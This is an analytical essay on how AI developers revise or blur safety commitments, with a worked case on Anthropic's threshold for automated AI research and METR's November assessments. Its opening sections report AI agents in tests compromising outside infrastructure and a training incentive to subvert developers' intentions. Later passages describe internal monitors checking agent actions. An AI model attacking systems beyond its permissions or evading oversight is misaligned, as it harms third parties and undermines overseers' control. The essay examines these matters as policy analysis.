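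OpenAI made a similar claim about its own safeguards but gave a number. It reran the test with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Outsiders could check that claim, although none seems to have done so. If a tenth of 10,000 agents would otherwise attack, ten would still attack after a hundredfold reduction. Companies also deliberately weaken their safeguards in some tests to learn what a model can do at its worst, so safeguards on the finished product can't make those tests safe.

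Anthropic did more than its first letter might suggest. In a post of August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing recent incidents. Both steps fit poorly with the claim that a wrongly configured test was the whole story. The halt had a price for safety as well, since the company gets less evidence about its models while outsiders can't test them. (Anthropic's later delay in training its next model doesn't belong on this list, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.)

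### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A developer can test a diagnosis of this kind by changing the set-up and the model separately. Suppose it rebuilds a faulty environment with harmless imitations of real companies, and one model attacks an outside system in 40 of 100 runs while another, trained differently, attacks in 2. The fault was the same, so the difference must come from the models. If both attack in about 40 runs, but neither does when the instructions make clear that the targets are real, the set-up is probably the cause.

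OpenAI found signs of the behaviour during training, months before the July test, so a fault in that test could not have caused them. Anthropic could publish the results of a similar search of its own training records. If Anthropic found no such signs, and its monitors were good enough to have caught them, its first explanation would look much stronger.

Outsiders should be able to examine these incidents because the developer has a stake in the findings. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them to learn which motives produced the behaviour and how training and deployment led to those motives. According to The Decoder, METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out these investigations, or at least review them. The August investigation covered the motives but could establish little about where they came from.

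OpenAI has since agreed to something closer to this, signing agreements on November 16 with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, recounts that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. But six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four specific claims, among them that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. That claim could well fail, given what OpenAI found in August about its own training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

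## Incentives to defend, revise or blur a commitment

The people who decide whether a developer's safety claim has failed usually helped choose the strategy behind it. They often own shares in the company, and they will have to explain the result in public. These incentives affect whether they defend the claim, revise it, or word it too vaguely to be disproved.

### Why organisations stick to a failing plan

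When people keep putting resources into a failing plan, psychologists call it escalation of commitment. In the best-known experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students acted as financial officers of a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others learned that another officer had already chosen. All of them then saw how the chosen division had done and split another $20 million between the two. Students gave the chosen division the most when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

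Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. On average, the participants gave these sums to the division that had received the original $10 million:

| Who chose the division | It then did well | It then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
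| Another officer | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave less after bad results than after good ones, the opposite of what Staw found. Those whose own choice had failed gave it less than half of the money. Pride may not explain all of the extra funding. Someone who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, and may still have thought so after a few bad years.

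Two other attempts did not reproduce Staw's finding. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), by Białek and colleagues, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, also found none, although they used the condition in which Staw's students had escalated most. However, *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of more than 160 studies that found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent money and time.

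The safest conclusion is that people favour plans they chose or paid for, but often change their minds after bad results. A developer whose claims never change after bad results therefore can't blame ordinary human stubbornness. In an experiment by McCain (1986), 100 business students escalated their investment at first and then withdrew, and they escalated less when they had other investments to choose from. A company that has prepared an alternative to its safety strategy may similarly find it easier to admit that the strategy has failed.

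People often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) when discussing beliefs that survive refutation. In it, Leon Festinger and two other psychologists described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. The psychologists claimed that when neither came, the believers became more convinced and started seeking converts.

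Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, uses archival documents to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. By his account, the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. One of the psychologists had also posed as a spiritual authority within the group, and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the main events. Kelly lists several studies of other groups in which failed prophecies reduced members' enthusiasm or efforts to convert people.

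The charge of deliberate deception depends on Kelly's reading of the documents. Other historians can check that reading because Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan have been open since early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. In the meantime, nobody should cite the book as proof that failed predictions strengthen beliefs. If Kelly is right, even a flying-saucer group gave up its belief soon after its prediction for a specific date failed, which is encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to make such predictions.

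An organisation can also correct every mistake it notices without questioning its plan. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris (1982) compares this to a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heat on and off without any check on whether 68 is the right temperature. He calls this single-loop learning and thinks it makes up the overwhelming majority of learning in organisations. In double-loop learning, the organisation also examines the instructions it has been following.

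OpenAI engaged in single-loop learning when it repaired the system that its agents had overloaded in July 2026 but didn't establish why they were sending so many messages. Anthropic came closer to double-loop learning when it reviewed its theory of change and asked whether capability thresholds had served their purpose. But a company can also start to question a premise because acting on it has become expensive, so double-loop learning isn't always a sign of openness to evidence.

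The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people get used to warning signs. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage these seals. When it did on earlier flights, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and kept flying, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She stressed that the engineers and managers were mostly following their organisation's rules, so looking for rule-breakers would not have revealed the problem.

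Something similar could happen at an AI company without anyone deciding to lower a standard. Staff might stop the test and investigate the first time a model gets around a restriction, but have a standard form for it by the tenth. A reader can check for this by comparing what a developer now treats as routine with what it once said would be alarming. This only works if the developer wrote down its original expectations, since people who have got used to something may not remember that it once surprised them.

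### Revenue and competition

Commercial pressure gives an AI company a reason to loosen a promise to delay a release, since delay hurts sales, and to keep believing that its models are safe, since that belief helps to sell them. Unless something opposes this pressure, the company will drift towards loose promises and fixed beliefs, which is the most worrying combination.

The pressure is stronger when a company has high fixed costs. Suppose a developer takes in $120 million a week and has fixed costs of $100 million, mostly for computing power it has agreed to buy. If delaying a model cuts its revenue by a quarter, a weekly surplus of $20 million becomes a loss of $10 million. With fixed costs of only $40 million, it would still have a surplus of $50 million a week during the delay. As fixed costs grow, a promise to delay can become much harder to keep even if its wording stays the same.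 Developers rarely publish how long a delay they could afford, but that figure would help outsiders judge such promises.

Companies sometimes act against their commercial interests. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic refuses to sell its services to companies controlled from China, even through other countries. He also says that it supports limits on exporting chips to China, although it depends heavily on industry partners who disagree. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei lists were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

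Competition can also favour caution, as when a bank or hospital prefers a supplier with a good safety record. This gives a company reason to take real precautions, but also to hide evidence that they don't work.

### Staff, shares and boards

A company that recruits people by appealing to a mission gives them a reason to hold it to its promises. Drake Thomas acknowledged that Anthropic's early policy helped it attract staff who cared about safety. Such people can threaten to leave if the company breaks its word. But they also have a personal reason to believe the mission is going well, because if it isn't, they may have spent years making the world more dangerous.

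Employees whose savings are mostly in company stock also have a financial reason to doubt a safety finding that would delay a major product. They will lose money if the product is delayed, so they may be slower to find the evidence convincing, even if they are honest.

Resignations can make a company more confident without any new evidence. Suppose 30 of a team's 100 members think a safeguard is inadequate, and 15 of them resign over it. The share of doubters falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent (15 of 85). If the company surveyed the team before and after, it could truthfully report that confidence in the safeguard had risen.

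Internal reporting gives employees an alternative to resigning. Williams and Freund describe two checks at Anthropic. Staff can anonymously report possible violations of its policy, and once a year a third party reviews whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. Both checks depend on what the policy requires, so an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no violation to report if the policy permits the release.

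A board of directors could in principle overrule managers who are too attached to a product. OpenAI's board tried something similar in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't make the removal last if the staff would not stay.

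Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give some of this power to people who own no shares in the company, and it let them choose directors. Because the trustees own no shares, they have one less reason to defend a doubtful safety claim. They still get much of their information from the managers whose claims they have to judge, though the outside reviews they may now request should help. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Trustees who expect this may avoid decisions that would cost the shareholders a great deal.

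### The penalty for a visible retreat

The public also influences how developers write their commitments, partly through how it treats people who change course. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports an experiment in which 429 people read about a chief executive whose company had nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers rated the executive higher for integrity and benevolence if the company finished the inferior product than if it abandoned it. The difference in ratings of ability was smaller and not statistically significant.

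In another of their experiments, participants could entrust money to a partner who had supposedly faced the same choice. On average, they sent 60 percent of their money to partners who had persisted and 47 percent to those who had given up. The greater trust was somewhat justified. When the researchers tested people who had really made the choice, those who persisted returned 35 percent of the money, slightly more than the 31 percent returned by those who gave up.

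These results don't carry over directly to safety frameworks, because finishing a bad product is different from keeping a promise. But they suggest that a developer that abandons a bad safety plan may lose trust even when the evidence justifies the decision. Dorison and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to persist when others could see their choice. The researchers suggest that decision makers may have already absorbed how others would judge them. If so, a developer may defend a failing plan even when nobody outside the company is watching.

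Developers are penalized for retreating from a commitment, so they have an incentive to word it vaguely from the start. People were angry when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but xAI promises so little in its current framework that it has almost nothing to retreat from.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might affect a company drafting a commitment. Suppose a precise promise earns the company 2 points of goodwill and a vague one earns 1. The precise promise has a 30 percent chance of needing a public revision, which would lose the company 5 points. On average, the precise promise is then worth 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5 points, less than the vague one. The company therefore has a reason to be vague even if it intends to keep its word.

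Critics could change this without forgiving every broken promise. If they halved the penalty for a revision that came with good evidence and a new test, the precise promise would be worth 1.25 points. They could also give less credit for vague promises. Removing the penalty altogether would be a mistake, because companies could then win goodwill with firm promises they never expected to keep. Williams and Freund take roughly this approach to Anthropic. They understand why some people lost trust in the company, largely accept its reasons for the change, and say that regaining that trust depends on following the new policy.

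### What the law rewards

Securities law gives AI developers another reason to word their commitments carefully. In the United States, a company that sells shares can be liable for materially false or misleading statements to investors. Courts often treat vague optimism as puffery, which no reasonable investor would rely on, so a company runs little legal risk by saying that it takes safety seriously. Investors may have a case, however, if it falsely says that outside testers spend two hundred hours attacking every model before release.

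Changing a sincere promise is usually not fraud, but it can still lead to an expensive dispute over whether the company was sincere. The law therefore encourages companies to describe their current practices accurately and to be cautious about future commitments. It also gives them a reason to disclose important risks, because omitting one can mislead investors. These legal incentives have become more relevant to safety commitments since Anthropic filed documents for a share offering in 2026.

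California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about their compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

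This exception favours companies that hold their beliefs as expectations. A developer that mistakenly said its filter worked could defend itself by showing that it had good evidence at the time. If it kept repeating the claim after forty successful attacks, it would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. The duty to justify changes also helps honest revision, because readers can compare the stated reason with the evidence. But the developer doesn't have to supply that evidence, so a plausible argument may be enough.

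Unfortunately, the duty to follow the framework also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company can only violate promises it has made, and a precise promise adds much more legal risk than a vague one. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. That defence is more useful to a company when the state can enforce the framework. The law may also have contributed to xAI dropping its numerical limit on dishonesty, though the embarrassment of having broken the limit would be reason enough.

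The fine is also small for a developer that earns $120 million a week, since $1 million is about an hour and a half of revenue. A public finding that the company had misled people about catastrophic risk would probably worry it more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach, with similar advantages and drawbacks. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, while California generally allows 15 days. These duties produce evidence that developers can't select, which makes it harder to protect a belief by keeping quiet about incidents that count against it. They don't directly reward either precise or vague promises.

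Illinois lawmakers have considered outside audits of AI developers. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company that promised almost nothing will pass most easily. Companies gain less by promising little if the auditor may also judge whether the framework is adequate.

The European Union's code of practice does more to limit minimal promises, because it prescribes some of a framework's contents, including measurable risk tiers. Companies that sign it must also record how and why they change their frameworks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code appeared in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

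Federal law could still override state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that it seemed intended to prevent states from blocking dangerous deployments, while setting an extremely high bar for the federal government to block them. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.

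The draft bill complicates Anthropic's record on regulation. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and in June 2026 he publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases. He accepts that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. A company can reasonably prefer one good federal law to many state laws, but replacing them with a federal law that imposes weak duties would remove some of the few safety commitments that anyone can currently enforce.

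### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses other public documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Calvin sees this as a way to promise less. He says Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker framework, and that the weaker framework has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. According to thezvi, Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

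The defence has some merit. If the voluntary policy were also the legally binding one, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to remove any promise the company might fail to keep. With two documents, the company can be ambitious in the voluntary one without risking a penalty. Anthropic takes a similar approach to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals give the public much more detail than existing laws require. The company says it borrowed this approach from the transparency laws it had been advocating.

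But the arrangement may leave the state able to enforce only the weaker document. Anthropic could then loosen its voluntary policy without having to justify the change under SB 53, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply if the company lied about following that policy. If Calvin is right about internal deployment, the gap is also important, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

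The two documents are what one would expect if the law discouraged ambitious promises. They don't show that Anthropic promises less overall, because it still publishes the more demanding policy. They also don't show whether the company wants room to improve its safeguards or to abandon them.

Later versions could help answer this. If Anthropic needs flexibility because it is still learning what works, it should be willing to make practices legally binding once it has followed them for long enough. The ASL-3 safeguards, in use since May 2025, are an obvious candidate, and regular Risk Reports could be another. If Anthropic still keeps practices like these out of its compliance framework after several years, avoiding liability will look like the better explanation.

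### Allowing for incentives when reading the record

A company's incentive to make a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. A reader can allow for the incentive by asking how likely the company would be to make the claim if it were false. If nearly every company with an unsafe model would also announce that its model is safe, the announcement is almost worthless as evidence, even if most companies making it are honest.

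A company's statements deserve more weight when they hurt the company, as when OpenAI blamed its own training for the July breach. Critics are likewise more convincing when they report something in the company's favour, because a watchdog group attracts attention by finding violations and a former employee may want to justify having left.

Explanations based on incentives can also become doctrines. In thezvi's summary, Amodei says one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the sacrifices he lists. If Anthropic releases a model early, a cynic can call it greedy, and if it holds the model back, the cynic can say it is advertising the model's power. Like Adler, the cynic can explain either outcome. Someone who believes that AI companies always put revenue first should therefore name something such a company would not do, such as giving up months of its lead over rivals when no law or customer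 required it, and be prepared to change their mind if a company does it.

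## A full worked case: Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

A reader can try all seven steps on a single commitment, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company set a numerical threshold, rewrote it more than once, let outsiders examine the evidence, and told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold.

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic worries that this could make all the other dangers in its policy develop very quickly, so that a company expecting two years to prepare for a dangerous model might have only one. It promises to take a list of precautions in that situation, and this promise rests on at least three beliefs. Until November, Anthropic believed that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress. It assumed that it would notice such a change in time to act. It also believes that its planned precautions make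 it acceptable to continue at the faster pace.

Measuring the pace could refute the first belief, and a record of noticing late would count against the second. Anthropic hasn't said what would refute the third.

### How the wording changed

In October 2024, Anthropic set a threshold that a model could cross by either fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or dramatically accelerating AI progress. In March 2025, Anthropic split these into two levels. Reaching either would lead to new security protections, as NBC DFW reported in *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

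The 2025 policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, made in one year. Anthropic measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more hardware. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly a thousandfold increase in one year (35 × 35 = 1,225). A model that crossed it would need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to keep out state-backed thieves.

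The February 2026 rewrite dropped the fixed safety levels for future models. The threshold now covers research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy or weapons, although Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, again gives two ways to cross it. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they caused a "dramatic acceleration". The first condition is now much harder to meet, because a model that replaced one junior researcher would no longer cross any threshold. Anthropic noted that an earlier threshold might be sensible but didn't add one.

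For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic explains the test with an example in which, in a normal year, computing power triples and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective. Effective computing power then grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving the 81-fold gain in one year, so an 18-fold gain would fall far short.

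Anthropic warns that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In the example, if computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of normal improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. A company could therefore double its researchers' output and remain well short of the threshold.

If the 9-fold figure is realistic, the new threshold is easier to reach than the thousandfold one from 2025. But Anthropic offers the figure only as an illustration, so readers can't be sure it is realistic.

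Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, made the test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

Suppose researchers are running out of easy ideas, and the yearly gain would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI, but AI's help keeps it at 9-fold. A 9-fold gain equals two years of 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. That meets this part of the April test. It doesn't meet the July one, because the company is progressing no faster than before. Under the July wording, constant progress can't cross the threshold by this route, however much of it depends on AI.

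There is a good case for this change. How long society has to prepare depends on how fast capabilities arrive, and a company can measure its past progress, whereas it can only estimate what would have happened without AI. But Anthropic still requires that estimate alongside the new comparison with past progress, so the change can only make the threshold harder to meet. Automated research could also be dangerous without speeding up progress, because people may lose track of how the company builds its models if AI does most of the research.

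Another edit between April and July attracted less attention. The threshold used to require that continuing the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but now requires that it seem "likely to lead" to it.

### The evidence up to August

Early in 2026, some people already doubted Anthropic's evidence. wunan, a user of LessWrong, quotes a critic who noted that Anthropic's models scored near the maximum on all of its tests of AI research ability, and that the typical heavy user at the company claimed to be twice as productive with AI. wunan did not believe the productivity claim, because METR had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. But if models score near the maximum on the tests and the surveys are unreliable, neither can rule out a dramatic acceleration.

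METR raised a related problem with Anthropic's first Risk Report. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report.

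Another estimate appeared on July 8, the day the new wording took effect. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models, assuming that the code was as good as before and no wordier. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and no one else had checked the mathematics. Even if Kwa is right, the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic had met the policy's test, because the policy distinguishes researchers' output from the rate of progress.

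Anthropic published its August Risk Report on the 14th. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not believe the pace had doubled. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* points out that the report's own charts showed capability growth accelerating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the best task-based tests were now saturated and that Anthropic rated the risk "low" with noticeably less conviction than before.

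In September, Anthropic published a new measure of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. A person still supervised this work, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. These figures show how fast Anthropic was handing work to AI, but they don't measure how fast the work was progressing.

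### METR's two November reports

On November 5, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, summarises the review. METR had read the unredacted Risk Report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had written publicly that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the factor was so close to 2.

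METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, the last day the report covered. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. But Anthropic had made the threshold harder to meet only a week before that date.

For the assessment, METR spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, examining Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and company forecasts, and interviewed about 15 key staff. The researchers measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

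Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's speed-up figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic estimated when it released Haiku 5.5 because METR added data on newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. Outsiders who looked only at released models could have missed part of the increase.

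| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, public version | Up to July 15 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | Up to July 15 | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, on releasing Opus 5.5 | September | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, on releasing Haiku 5.5 | Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, index of benchmarks | Since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
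| METR's overall judgement | October 2026 | About 2 (1.3–3) |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess, though very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Staff using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

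METR also gave reasons it might have overestimated the speed-up. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program can grade and not extend to messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

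One reason to take the speed-up of 1.9 seriously is that it surprised the people who found it, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Whether METR's figures meet the test

Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but treats its assessment as her colleagues' work. The published figures support a less certain conclusion, because METR compared the current pace only with the historical one, and Anthropic must also compare it with the pace it would expect today without AI.

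If the historical pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, other causes account for the remaining 0.18, and the pace without AI would be about 1.18. The current pace is only 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which doesn't meet the test. But METR's figures are uncertain enough to allow other answers. If progress without AI would have slowed to 0.9, the current pace would be 2.1 times that. Anthropic would then have met the April version of this comparison but not the July version, because 1.9 is less than twice the historical pace.

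The baseline is also open to argument. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. If that faster progress lasted for three generations of models without significant help from AI, it would become the new baseline. A baseline of 1.3 would reduce the ratio to about 1.5 (1.9 ÷ 1.3). Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by naming the period it uses.

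The less noticed edit, from "could lead" to "likely", may matter more than the new comparison. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the investigation. It concluded that there was a "significant risk" that further progress would bring faster acceleration. That conclusion meets the April policy's requirement that the trend "could lead" to more acceleration, but perhaps not the revised requirement that it seem "likely" to.

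### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

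Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster.

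This is a strong argument for hiding the methods, but a weaker one for hiding everything METR considered important, which included forecasts of how future models would score. Someone could learn much less about how to build a model from a predicted score than from a description of its training. Anthropic could also show the full report to a small group of experts who agree to keep it confidential. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and suggests on his blog, thezvi, that Congress should subpoena it.

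Because of the redactions, other groups can't repeat METR's analysis, so if METR made a mistake with the redacted evidence, outsiders probably won't find it. But the redactions don't show that Anthropic was hiding a worse answer. McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and METR could publish its headline figure, which was unwelcome to anyone who had relied on the August report.

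### The three filings and the Mythos 5.2 card

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Anthropic said that it had not identified any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

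Anthropic's November 2 admission is direct evidence against the belief that the company would notice an acceleration in time. The admission also weakens the reassurance Anthropic gave in August, because a company that has missed one acceleration could easily report that all is well during the next.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated November 9. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. A day later, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

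These statements are compatible, as Zinner notes, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy has allowed Anthropic to rely on expectations since at least April, so the company did not add this option just to use it in November.

Allowing it makes sense because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind them is done. If Anthropic had waited for statistical proof, with the whole 95 percent interval above 2, the central estimate would have had to reach about 2.5 first (2 × 1.9 ÷ 1.5), assuming the interval kept its present proportions. By then, progress would be well past the speed Anthropic had named as dangerous.

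But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectation, because it did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. If it had predicted a speed-up of 2.3 by March, for example, a later measurement of 1.6 would show it was wrong. Without such a prediction, it could respond to a low figure by saying that the models it had in mind had not arrived yet.

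Anthropic gave the news little publicity. As of November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who read only the company's safety publications would have learned that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but not that Anthropic itself had met it.

### What the determination required

Under the policy, Anthropic will carry out ambitious research projects at this threshold on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It will systematically assess whether its models behave as intended, and improve its internal testing until its staff find more ways past its safeguards than participants in its public bounty programmes do. It will also report on all this and have at least one outside party review the report.

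Some of this work had begun earlier. Mint reports that by August an automated monitor was checking every action by AI agents on the company's most-used internal research platform before they could carry it out. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. This is progress towards "eyes on everything", but the policy covers all critical development work, not just one platform.

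Several of the duties are useful, and an outsider could check some of them. The bounty comparison, for example, could show a clear failure if Anthropic published both sets of results. But none of the duties requires Anthropic to slow down. The stronger measures, such as security at roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five levels, are only recommendations for the whole industry. Under the 2025 policy, by contrast, Anthropic would have had to pause training if it lacked the required ASL-4 security. Mowshowitz had complained in thezvi that the February version "is a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and thought it especially weak on automated research.

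The policy's appendix also contains two conditional delays for models that cross the threshold. One applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, but Dario Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic can easily conclude that it lacks one. The other applies only if every close competitor has strong safety measures, and it is hard to believe that they all do after the break-ins of the summer. The threshold has therefore probably not obliged Anthropic to delay anything.

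On November 5, McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy. The report does not appear to have come out by the start of December. The delay is minor, especially since he gave no date, but the report should contain the reasoning that investors did not get.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic did slow down, although its policy probably didn't require it to. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Amodei described it as a proactive step to meet a higher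 standard of safety.

Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security work. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays".

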